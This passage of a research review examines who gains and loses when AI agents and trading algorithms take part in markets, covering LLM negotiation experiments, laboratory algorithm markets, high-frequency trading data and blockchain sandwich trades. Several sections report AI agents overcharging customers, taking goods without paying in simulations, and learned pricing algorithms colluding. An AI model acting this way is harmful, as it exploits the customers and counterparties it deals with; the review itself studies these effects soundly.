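Whether the customers lost depends on the baseline. They would have earned $102 by staying out of the market and averaged about $107 in it, so the dishonest market hardly changed their income, while the sellers made $92. But the market produced only about half the total possible with honest treatment.

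A rule that forced sellers to solve the customer's problem brought every customer into the one-round market. Selfish sellers still overcharged, but customers got the treatment they needed, so the overcharging only moved money from customers to sellers. Instructing sellers to maximize the combined payoff over 16 rounds also helped customers, who earned $405, but the sellers lost $60, and no real business could keep operating at a loss.

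Theft can also destroy value. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) simulates a barter market in which an agent can accept another's goods and deliver nothing in return. A unit costs 1 to produce and is worth 3 to an agent that needs it, so a fair swap gives each side 2. If one agent makes nothing and takes the other's unit, it gets 3 and the victim loses 1. Compared with a fair swap, the thief is 1 better off and the victim is 3 worse off. When traders could ask a neutral program to carry out their exchanges, the most effective attack lowered honest agents' payoffs by 13.3 per cent but did not stop them from trading.

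### Stronger and weaker negotiators

When two agents bargain over one item, a better negotiator can get a larger share of the surplus or close a deal that would otherwise have failed. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) treats these as separate abilities.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had agents of unequal ability trade the belongings of 69 employees. In two of its four parallel markets, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or by the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, when the average price was about $20. One broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and for $38 when Haiku did.

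These price differences are transfers, since the same item changes hands either way. But Opus users also completed about two more deals each. Those deals might have created new surplus, if Haiku would have failed to arrange them, or Opus users might have taken them from Haiku users. The interviews before the experiment recorded many people's asking prices and what they would pay, so researchers could estimate the surplus in the mixed markets and compare it with the surplus in the two Opus-only markets. The employees exchanged goods based only on the deals from one Opus-only market, so nobody paid the prices from the mixed markets.

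People with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice. They rated their deals just as fair as Opus users rated theirs, and of the 28 people who used Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku result. Some may have liked the items more, which matters for surplus but does not appear in the price.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence that less capable agents predictably lose in negotiations. But *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found an exception in simulated supply-chain bargaining, where GPT-5.2 reached more balanced deals than smaller models and left more of the surplus to the seller. A company that chose GPT-5.2 as its buying agent because it was the most capable model could pay more as a result.

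## Laboratory markets where people trade with algorithms

Researchers can measure surplus directly in a laboratory market because they choose the participants' private values. They can also randomly assign groups of people to markets with or without an algorithm. If payoffs then differ by more than chance would explain, the algorithm caused the difference.

Corgnet and colleagues used both features to test two simple trading algorithms. One raised the total gains and kept nearly all of the increase. The other was more profitable, but mostly at the expense of the people it traded with.

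### One seat for a person or an algorithm

Each market had eight traders and lasted 100 seconds. Anyone could post an offer to buy or sell a unit of the asset, or accept someone else's. At the end, a unit was worth either 20 or 80 points to its owner. Five high-value traders received another 10 points for every unit they held. The other three did not, and one of them, a large trader, had three times as many units and three times as much cash as each of the other two.

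The three low-value traders started with 20 units between them. Each unit that moved from one of them to a high-value trader added 10 points to the total, so trading could create at most 200 points.

At first, the traders knew only that 20 and 80 were equally likely. Between 40 and 60 seconds into the market, a public announcement revealed which was correct.

A person played the large trader in ten groups, a limit-order algorithm in ten others, and a market-order algorithm in the last ten. Every group traded in 20 markets. The limit-order algorithm offered to buy at five points below what a unit was worth to it and to sell at five points above, and improved its prices when someone else competed. The market-order algorithm only accepted other traders' offers. It took any offer that gave it an expected profit, and rechecked every waiting offer the instant the news came out. Participants in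 the algorithm groups knew that a computer was playing the large trader, but not how it traded.

### Who got the gains

The table shows traders' average gains in points per market, compared with what they would have had if nobody had traded. The figures come from Corgnet and colleagues' published averages.

| Large trader | Large trader's gain | Seven other people's gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
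| Person | −15 | +75 | +60 |
| Limit-order algorithm | +35 | +77 | +112 |
| Market-order algorithm | +88 | −11 | +77 |

The limit-order algorithm raised the total by 52 points and earned 50 more than the person it replaced. The market-order algorithm earned 103 more than that person, while the other seven traders lost 86 and, on average, would have done slightly better by not trading.

Corgnet and colleagues report that the markets achieved 35 per cent of the possible gains with only people trading, 60 per cent with the limit-order algorithm and 43 per cent with the market-order one. These percentages match their regression estimates, which are about four points higher than the raw averages in the table. They don't treat the rise from 35 to 43 per cent as a change in welfare, because it could easily be due to chance. A sizeable improvement is still possible, since the 95 per cent confidence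 interval for the market-order algorithm's effect on the total runs from about −21 to +55 points.

The limit-order algorithm's effect on the other people's results is also uncertain. Their average barely changed, but the confidence interval for the change runs from −56 to +60 points. The algorithm probably kept most of the 52 points it added, though the experiment can't rule out that people got a good part of them.

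Only the market-order algorithm hurt the human traders, and it was also the more profitable one. Corgnet and colleagues calculate that it earned 49 per cent more than the limit-order algorithm, and the averages in the table suggest an even bigger gap. A firm that cared only about profit would therefore choose the market-order design.

No one would have spotted a problem from the usual measures of market quality, which improved when the algorithms traded. When only people traded, 51 per cent of trades took place at prices between what a unit was worth to low-value and high-value traders. This share rose to 65 per cent with the market-order algorithm and 75 per cent with the limit-order one, while price volatility fell by 47 and 64 per cent respectively. The limit-order algorithm also cut the average spread to almost nothing, but people were no better off on average.

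### Offers that the news made obsolete

The market-order algorithm made much of its profit in the second after the announcement. Suppose a high-value trader has offered to buy a unit at 50 when the bad news arrives. The unit is now worth 30 to that trader and 20 to the algorithm, which immediately sells the trader one at 50. The algorithm gains 30 and the trader loses 20.

The total rises by 10 in this case because the unit ends up with someone who values it more. Good news can lower the total. If a high-value trader has offered to sell at 60 and the news makes the unit worth 90 to that trader and 80 to the algorithm, the algorithm gains 20 by buying it and the seller loses 30, so the total falls by 10. These effects may partly cancel out, which would help explain why the algorithm changed the total so little while moving so much money between traders.

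In markets with the market-order algorithm, an average of 3.4 trades took place within a second of the news, compared with 0.8 in markets with only people. Corgnet and colleagues attribute 93 per cent of people's losses to these additional trades. Those losses come to about 32 points per trade, close to the 30-point jump in the asset's value. In half of the markets, people knew exactly when the news would come, but this made no measurable difference to their payoffs.

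They did learn from experience to leave fewer outdated offers open, and the estimated trends over the 20 markets show the effect. In the first market, the total was about 12 points lower with the market-order algorithm than with people only, but in the last it was about 46 points higher, nearly as large an improvement as the limit-order algorithm's. The other seven people's estimated loss shrank from 118 points to 53, although this decline could be due to chance. The average result may therefore make the algorithm look worse for the market as a whole than it would be among experienced traders, who would still lose money to it.

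### High and low scorers

After trading, the participants answered four short puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. Corgnet and colleagues compared people who got at least one right with people who got none right. These are their average payoffs per market, in points, without the large trader:

| Large trader | No correct answers | At least one correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 604 | 657 |
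| Limit-order algorithm | 623 | 647 |
| Market-order algorithm | 609 | 628 |

Both algorithms narrowed the gap between high and low scorers, from 53 points to 23 with one and 18 with the other. Corgnet and colleagues conclude that algorithms can benefit unsophisticated traders, but the evidence that low scorers gained is weak. Their improvement could be due to chance with either algorithm, especially the market-order one (*p* = 0.66, compared with 0.07 for the other). The clearest change is that high scorers lost 29 points with the market-order algorithm.

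Low scorers may have protected themselves by trading less. They made 6.1 trades per market when only people took part and 4.5 when an algorithm was present. High scorers traded about as often with or without an algorithm, and they traded with the algorithms more than low scorers did. With the market-order algorithm, the share of high scorers' trades that had an expected loss rose from 23 to 36 per cent.

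### Small stakes and fixed rules

The losses were small in real money. The market-order algorithm cost the average person about 12 points per market, or 45 cents, and only one randomly chosen market counted toward each person's pay. The participants were not professional traders, who might have cancelled their offers before a scheduled announcement or used software to do it. Each market had at most one algorithm, so no second algorithm could compete for the outdated offers or post better offers.

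Neither algorithm learned, but an agent trained to maximize profit could easily discover that accepting outdated offers is profitable, because the rule is simple. If people responded by posting fewer offers, though, the agent might learn that it earns more in the long run by leaving some outdated offers alone.

The limit-order algorithm always used a five-point markup, and a different markup might change its profit and its effect on people. Corgnet, DeSantis and Siemroth (2025), in *Revision to "algorithmic trader experiment"*, registered a new experiment that varies each algorithm's required profit. The registration lists no results.

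### When posting offers takes more

Corgnet and colleagues recommend exchange rules that favor limit-order algorithms over market-order ones, such as paying rebates to traders who post offers and charging those who accept them. But another experiment suggests an algorithm that posts offers can sometimes take more from people than one that only accepts them.

Angerer, Neugebauer and Shachat (2023), in *Arbitrage bots in experimental asset markets*, had groups of eight or nine people trade two assets over ten periods. Asset A paid a random dividend each period, and asset B paid the same dividend plus 24. With five dividends left, B should therefore cost 120 more than A. If one trader then offers to sell A at 100 and another offers to buy B at 250, a bot can buy A, sell B and make a guaranteed profit of 30.

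Nobody in this experiment had a private value, so trading could not create the kind of surplus Corgnet and colleagues measured, and everything a bot earned came from the human traders. Two bots only accepted offers, one immediately and the other after a delay. A third also posted offers in one asset whenever it could cover them with a person's offer in the other.

| Bot | Taken from people per market | Average gap between B's price and the price A implied |
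|---|---|---|
| None | | 32% |
| Slow, accepts offers | 329 | 18% |
| Fast, accepts offers | 993 | 18% |
| Posts and accepts offers | 1,220 | 10% |

The fast bot took three times as much as the slow one without bringing the two prices closer together. The bot that posted offers took the most, but it was also the only one to bring prices closer to the value of the expected dividends. Its profit was about 3 per cent of each person's starting wealth of 4,180. Angerer and colleagues found no sign that people with low puzzle scores lost more to the bots than others did.

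The two designs ranked differently again in *Does Algorithmic Trading Attenuate Asset Price Bubbles*, where a market-making algorithm earned about as much as the human traders and reduced mispricing by 21 per cent. A "sniper" algorithm earned significantly more than the human traders but reduced mispricing less.

### Fast bots that lost to people

Bots that adapt to the market can also lose money to people. Peng, Shachat and colleagues (2023), in *Speed traps*, used bots that start with a target profit margin and adjust it after seeing which offers other traders accept. Fast bots acted about every second and slow ones about every five seconds. Buyers and sellers had private values and costs.

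With six people on each side, the sellers got 49 per cent of the possible surplus and the buyers got 50 per cent. When fast bots replaced the buyers, the human sellers' share rose to 79 per cent and the bots got only 17 per cent. When fast bots replaced the sellers instead, the human buyers got 84 per cent. The bots lowered their demands too quickly, and people took advantage. The markets still achieved at least 96 per cent of the possible surplus, so most of what the bots gave up went to people. People's advantage shrank over the eight trading periods but did not disappear. Slow bots made no significant difference to people's earnings.

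In markets with three people and three fast bots on each side, the bot buyers earned more than the human buyers. It would be easy to conclude that they did so at people's expense, but the shares of the possible surplus suggest otherwise:

| | Buyers' share (three traders) | Sellers' share (three traders) |
|---|---|---|
| People, in markets with people only | 25.1% | 24.4% |
| People, in mixed markets | 24.8% | 24.2% |
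| Fast bots, in mixed markets | 29.9% | 20.0% |

The first row is half of what all six people on each side earned. People earned about as much in the mixed markets as they would have without bots. The bot buyers' advantage almost exactly matched the bot sellers' disadvantage, so the bots appear to have gained mainly from one another. Peng and colleagues ran only eight sessions of each kind, so small differences between the rows mean little.

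### People who undercut a trained algorithm

Two experiments had people compete with algorithms that had learned to collude. In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, Werner (2025) trained pricing algorithms by Q-learning and fixed their strategies before they faced people. In markets with two sellers, an algorithm and a person set about the same prices as two people did, but two algorithms set higher prices. In markets with three sellers, a single algorithm made prices more competitive.

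In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), Normann, Rulié and colleagues let 200 participants decide whether to use Werner's algorithm, while another 100 had to set prices themselves. Two sellers compete for 60 simulated customers, who each pay up to 4 for an item that costs nothing to supply. The algorithm charges 4 as long as its rival does. If the rival charges less, the algorithm drops its price to 1 and returns to 4 once both have charged 1.

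Suppose a person undercuts the algorithm by charging 3, and then both charge 1 in the next round. These are the total payoffs over the two rounds:

| | Both charge 4 | Person undercuts |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 240 | 210 |
| Algorithm's owner | 240 | 30 |
| Customers | 0 | 240 |

Undercutting the algorithm costs the person 30 and the algorithm's owner 210, and customers gain the full 240. Many participants undercut it anyway. When participants who chose the algorithm had to accept its prices, prices in the first game were higher than with people only. By the fifth and last game, fewer people used the algorithm, and prices were lower than with people only, whether or not users could override it. Normann and colleagues chose an algorithm that colludes successfully with copies of itself, but letting people choose whether to use it ended up benefiting customers.

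## Records from real exchanges

Exchanges and regulators keep records of millions of real trades. Some of these records identify the firm behind each trade, but they don't show how the firm's programs decide what to do. Most of the research concerns high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade within fractions of a second and usually end the day holding little. Researchers can rarely tell whether a given program learns from experience or follows fixed rules. As recently as 2026, *AI in capital markets*, a report by the Dutch market regulator AFM, discussed what supervisors should do before AI trading agents are "deployed at scale".

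The evidence therefore applies to learned agents only by analogy. The analogy is closest when a fast firm profits from a pattern in other people's orders, because a learned agent could find the same pattern, and weaker when the firm profits from being a few microseconds faster than everyone else.

### Ten fast firms and four large investors

Van Kervel and Menkveld tested three models of trading around large orders, using data from two mutual funds, a sovereign wealth fund and a pension fund. The data covered 801,341 trades by these investors in the 30 Swedish index stocks between January 2011 and March 2013. The researchers joined the trades into 5,136 metaorders, which were worth $2.2 million on average and took a little over four hours. At the time, Nasdaq's Stockholm exchange named the member firms on both sides of every trade at the end of each day, so the researchers could follow ten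 large high-frequency firms, including Citadel, Optiver and Virtu.

When an institution was buying, the ten firms sold at first, and within a few hours they had sold about $20,000 more than they had bought. If the order lasted more than about seven hours, they bought back what they had sold and kept buying, until they held about $300,000 of shares after 20 hours. When an institution was selling, the firms switched from buying to selling after about two hours, although their selling became statistically significant only in orders that lasted more than seven. Only about a sixth of the institutions' purchases and a tenth of their sales lasted long enough for the firms to trade significantly in the same direction as the institution.

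The firms might have been reacting to market conditions rather than to the institution. To check, van Kervel and Menkveld matched each order with a period when the same stock had similar trading volume, returns, volatility and order imbalance but none of the four institutions was trading. In these periods, too, the firms mostly sold when the price rose and bought when it fell. They did not later switch to buying in the periods matched with purchases, though the pattern for sales was less clear. The early trading against an order therefore looks partly like ordinary market making, while the later trading with it seems to be a response to the order itself.

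The firms traded most strongly in the same direction as the orders that turned out to be best informed, as the back-running model predicts. After the firms switched to trading alongside the institutions, the average institution cut its trading from 6,530 to 3,020 shares every five minutes, possibly because it had noticed the switch.

Van Kervel and Menkveld found that investors' slippage averaged $4,294 per order. A one-standard-deviation increase in the firms' trading in the same direction as the order was associated with $4,480 more slippage for the investor and $850 more gross profit for the firms. When the firms traded in the opposite direction, the investor's slippage was not significantly different.

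These dollar figures come from a regression table in the 2017 working paper, which gives them as $4,460 and $860. Van Kervel and Menkveld's published version (*Journal of Finance*, 2019) uses the same 5,136 orders and ten firms, and reports the same turn after seven hours.

### Why the investor's cost exceeds the firms' profit

The investor's additional cost is more than five times the firms' additional profit, partly because a higher price applies to everything the investor still has to buy, whoever sells it. Suppose a fund has $1 million of shares left to buy when fast firms buy $200,000 of the same shares and push the price up by 0.2 per cent. The fund pays $2,000 more. The firms paid 0.1 per cent above the old price on average, so they make only $200 when they resell to the fund. The other $1,800 goes to everyone else who sold to the fund or the firms at the higher prices.

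Other traders may also have been following the same orders. The Swedish records don't distinguish hedge funds and bank trading desks from ordinary investors. They also leave out the 35 per cent of exchange trading that took place on other exchanges, so the $850 excludes any profit the ten firms made there.

The $4,480 also probably overstates what the firms cost the investor. They traded alongside the best-informed orders, and if good news was about to raise the price, the fund would have paid more for its later slices even without the firms. A one-standard-deviation increase in the firms' trading with the order was associated with a lasting price movement of about 15 basis points, compared with an average of 6. Orders that move the price a lot are also easier to detect, so the firms may be drawn to high-cost orders as well as adding to their cost. Van Kervel and Menkveld warn of this bias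 and do not claim that the firms caused the additional cost.

But the data contain only completed trades, so the $4,480 leaves out any shares an investor gave up trying to trade after the firms changed direction.

The firms didn't earn much overall. Their gross profit averaged $285 per institutional order, on $13.1 million of trading. Nasdaq charged half a basis point for market orders, which the firms used for about 39 per cent of their trades. If they paid that fee and nothing for limit orders, about $255 of the $285 would have gone to fees.

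Profits this thin are compatible with van Kervel and Menkveld's suggestion that the firms lose money to small orders while looking for large ones. If they do, investors as a group need not lose. The data can't confirm this because they don't include small investors' costs. In the data, the investors whose orders the firms followed do appear to have paid more, but it isn't clear how much of the increase the firms caused.

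### Canada's fee on messages

A change in fees provides better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison between orders. In April 2012, Canada's market regulator began charging traders based on how many messages they sent to exchanges. The fee affected high-frequency market makers most because they constantly post, change and cancel orders. In *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades*, Korajczyk and Murphy (2019) studied about 1.2 million institutional trades from January 2012 to June 2013.

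After the change, the fast traders sent about 20 per cent fewer messages. Institutions' price impact costs, which grow with the size of the trade, fell by about 15 per cent, while their fixed costs, mainly the spread, rose by about three basis points. The two effects cancelled out for trades of about $2 million, so smaller institutional trades became more expensive and larger ones cheaper.

If price impact in basis points is proportional to trade size, the saving is three basis points at $2 million and six at $4 million. After the higher fixed cost, a $4 million trade would cost $1,200 less than before the fee, and a $500,000 trade would cost about $110 more.

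Price impact fell most, by about 28 per cent, for institutions whose past trades had been the most profitable. For the others, the reduction was small and statistically weaker. Korajczyk and Murphy conclude that informed investors pay more when fast traders can change their orders cheaply. In a later article, *Do High-Frequency Traders Improve your Implementation Shortfall?* (2020), they say the fee increased the subsidy that informed traders receive from uninformed ones. In other words, before the fee, fast traders protected themselves from adverse selection, and uninformed traders shared the benefit through narrower spreads.

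The fast traders could raise the cost of large orders without looking for them. A market maker that has sold shares to an institution usually wants to buy them back, which puts it in competition with that institution. Korajczyk and Murphy found that fast traders with moderate positions closed 32.4 per cent of them within 15 minutes when an institutional trade was under way, compared with 21.6 per cent when none was. They attribute the difference to what the fast traders learn from the institution's orders. Past returns and imbalances between buy and sell orders predicted when an institution was trading. Both are public, so a learning agent could use them too.

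In other research on the same fee, the result depends on whose costs are measured. Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013), in *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?*, found that spreads across the market rose by 9 per cent. Institutions paid more for their market orders, but retail investors did not. In a later version, which Korajczyk and Murphy summarize, retail investors' effective spreads rose by 0.9 basis points. Costs rose by 4.9 basis points when institutions used only immediately executable orders and by 1.2 when they also posted waiting orders, though the smaller increase could have been due to chance.

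These results don't contradict the benefit to the largest orders. Korajczyk and Murphy also find a higher cost for the average institutional trade, even though the largest trades gained. But both studies compare periods before and after one date, so anything else that changed in Canadian markets around April 2012 could have contributed.

### Conflicting results in other markets

In a 2013 draft of *A Blessing or a Curse?*, Tong matched institutional trades with records of high-frequency trading in 120 US stocks. Institutions' trading costs were about a third higher when high-frequency activity was one standard deviation higher. Tong concludes that high-frequency trading raised these costs, and describes high-frequency traders as an expensive and short-lived source of liquidity when institutions' buying and selling are out of balance.

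But Tong's data on fast trading are daily, as van Kervel and Menkveld point out, so the data can't show what fast traders did during a particular order. Important news could attract fast traders and also make large orders expensive, even if the fast traders didn't add to the cost.

Brogaard and co-authors avoided some of this problem in *High-frequency trading and the execution costs of institutional investors* by studying technology upgrades that let the London Stock Exchange process orders faster between 2007 and 2011. High-frequency trading increased after the upgrades, but institutional investors' trading costs did not measurably change.

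An exchange chooses when to upgrade without knowing which large orders will arrive that week, so reverse causation is less of a concern. But a faster exchange may also help other traders, which could offset any harm from the additional high-frequency trading. Institutional costs also vary a lot from order to order. The finding is good evidence against a very large average effect, but much weaker evidence against an effect on the longest or best-informed orders, where the Swedish and Canadian studies found one.

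The pattern may not extend to other assets. *High-frequency trading and institutional trading costs* (2020) looked for back-running in Canadian government bond futures from 2009 to 2015. It rejected the hypothesis that fast traders preyed on institutions, and found limited evidence that fast trading lowered institutions' trading costs. A plausible reason is that an institution rarely knows much about a government bond that other traders don't, so following its orders is less profitable than following a stock picker's.

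The effect of fast traders may also depend on who handles the order. Many exchanges let brokers pay for colocation, placing their computers in the exchange's data center. Sagade, Scharnowski and Westheide, in *Broker colocation and the execution costs of customer and proprietary orders* (2026), found that colocated brokers executed large orders at much lower cost, and that encounters with high-frequency traders affected these costs less. Their customers' orders cost substantially more than the orders the brokers placed for themselves. A customer can therefore still face higher costs even if the broker has the technology to avoid them. But customers may place different kinds of orders, so the gap doesn't by itself show that brokers neglect them.

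### What speed races cost

Fast traders also profit from offers that have just become outdated, as the market-order algorithm did in Corgnet and colleagues' laboratory markets. When the price of a future rises, for example, firms race to buy related shares at the old price before market makers can cancel their offers. Ordinary trading records show only the winner of the race. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) used London Stock Exchange messages from 2015, which include the failed attempts to trade or cancel.

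Each stock in the FTSE 100 index of large companies had about one race a minute, and the most common duration was five to ten millionths of a second. Races accounted for about a fifth of trading volume. The average race was worth about half a tick, but together they amounted to a tax on trading of roughly half a basis point. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating these races would reduce the cost of liquidity by 17 per cent, and that races are worth about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide.

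Half a basis point on the average Swedish metaorder would be about $110, far less than its average slippage of $4,294. But the races affect everybody who trades, since market makers have to widen their spreads to recover their losses. Most of that money passes from investors to the firms that win. It becomes a net loss to the extent that firms spend it on faster equipment, because being a millionth of a second faster than a rival does little for anyone else. Six firms accounted for more than 80 per cent of the wins and losses, so the market makers that lose one race often win others.

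### Market makers that leave one another's offers alone

Fast traders may also decline to race when the offer belongs to another market maker. *Anonymity, Signaling, and Collusion in Limit Order Books* (Cartea, Chang and Graumans, 2025) studies exchange-traded funds (ETFs), baskets of assets that trade like shares, on Euronext Amsterdam. Orders there are anonymous, but market makers post much larger orders than retail investors do, so they can guess which ones belong to other market makers. Cartea and colleagues had data that identified the traders, so they could check who traded with whom.

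According to ETF.com (2025), the data covered about 390,000 transactions, worth €3.2 billion, in 367 ETFs in January 2022. Market makers were over 2,000 times more likely to immediately take an offer that improved on the best price when it came from a retail investor than when it came from another market maker. Cartea and colleagues found this consistent with collusion.

When a market maker fills a retail investor's order, the loss may fall on another trader. Suppose market makers are bidding 100.00 and asking 100.04, and a retail investor bids 100.02. A market maker immediately sells to the investor, who gets the price they chose, two cents below the ask. But the next impatient seller now gets 100.00 instead of 100.02, and the market maker can buy back the share at a profit of two cents. That seller never traded with the retail investor and may not know that the better bid existed. Cartea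 and colleagues' model includes this effect, with market makers sharing the business of impatient investors who would otherwise have traded with a retail order.

The Association of Proprietary Traders, which represents market makers, rejected the finding. It told ETF.com that market makers' orders are naturally large and easy to recognize. It also said that market makers form their own views of what an ETF is worth, so they seldom want to trade at one another's prices, while retail investors care more about trading quickly. This could explain some of the gap without any agreement. Cartea said the team had examined other explanations and that none fully accounted for the behavior. The pattern of trades alone can't show whether the firms are cooperating deliberately, as with the learned agents that kept prices high without communicating, but the seller in the example loses two cents in either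 case.

### Computing the loss on a blockchain exchange

On a stock exchange, nobody knows exactly what price an investor would have received without the fast trader. Some blockchain exchanges make this much easier to calculate. They hold pools of two assets and set prices by a public formula, and anyone can see the trades and their order. Investors called liquidity suppliers deposit the assets and receive the trading fees.

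A common formula keeps the product of the two amounts in a pool constant. Suppose a pool contains 1,000 tokens and $100,000, and a token is worth $100 elsewhere. Without fees, a user who pays in $5,000 receives about 47.6 tokens. That leaves about 952.4 tokens and $105,000 in the pool, and their product is still 100 million.

In a sandwich trade, a program sees the user's pending order, buys just before it and sells just after. If the program first spends $5,000 itself, the user's $5,000 buys only 43.3 tokens. The program then sells its 47.6 tokens for $5,475. Normally, another trader would notice that the pool's price was too high after the user's purchase and sell tokens to it until the price was back at $100. That trader also earns less. With tokens valued at $100, the sandwich has these effects:

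| | Change in dollars |
|---|---|
| Program | +475 |
| User | −433 |
| Trader who restores the price | −42 |

The user's loss is close to the program's profit here, unlike in the Swedish stock market, because only one purchase takes place at the higher price and the program captures nearly all of the difference. Fees of 0.3 per cent would change the result slightly, as the program would pay the liquidity suppliers about $30 on its two trades. Users can protect themselves by setting a worst acceptable price, but if they set it too tightly, an ordinary price movement will make their trade fail.

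Qin, Zhou and Gervais (2022), in *Quantifying Blockchain Extractable Value*, counted 750,529 sandwiches on the Ethereum blockchain between December 2018 and August 2021. The sandwiches made a total profit of about $174 million, an average of $232 each. That total is what the programs earned, so it only approximates what users lost.

A program can also use advance knowledge of an order to give the user a better price. It adds a large amount of both assets to the pool just before the trade and withdraws them just after, a practice called just-in-time liquidity. The user gets a better price because the trade moves the price less in a larger pool. The program collects most of the fee, which would otherwise have gone to the pool's existing suppliers.

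Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Just-in-Time (JIT) Liquidity Attacks on Uniswap V3*, found 36,671 of these attacks over 20 months on Uniswap, a large exchange of this kind. On average, users' prices were 0.139 per cent better and the existing suppliers' share of the pool shrank by 85 per cent. At these averages, a user making a $1 million trade with a 0.05 per cent fee would save $1,390, and the existing suppliers would receive $75 of the $500 fee instead of all of it.

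The user whose order the program exploits therefore gains, and the suppliers lose. If just-in-time programs take the most profitable trades and leave existing suppliers with better-informed traders, some suppliers may eventually withdraw their money. Users whose trades are too small to attract a program would then trade in a shallower pool at worse prices.

Advance knowledge of an order can also help when the trader reveals it voluntarily. *Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade* (2026) studies Hyperliquid, a blockchain exchange where some TWAP orders are publicly visible while they run. In the large majority of its markets, visible orders had lower trading costs than hidden ones. Hidden orders tended to cost more when they were on the same side as visible ones. One explanation is that traders without private information are more willing to show their orders, so other traders become more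 suspicious of hidden orders.

If this is right, the saving should be larger in markets where adverse selection is more severe. The study tested this and found no such pattern, though its measures of adverse selection covered whole markets and may have been too coarse. Traders also chose whether to show their orders, so someone with valuable information might not save as much by showing theirs. Still, it is hard to reconcile the idea that predictable orders are always expensive with the fact that visible TWAP orders on Hyperliquid cost less, even though anyone could have traded ahead of them.
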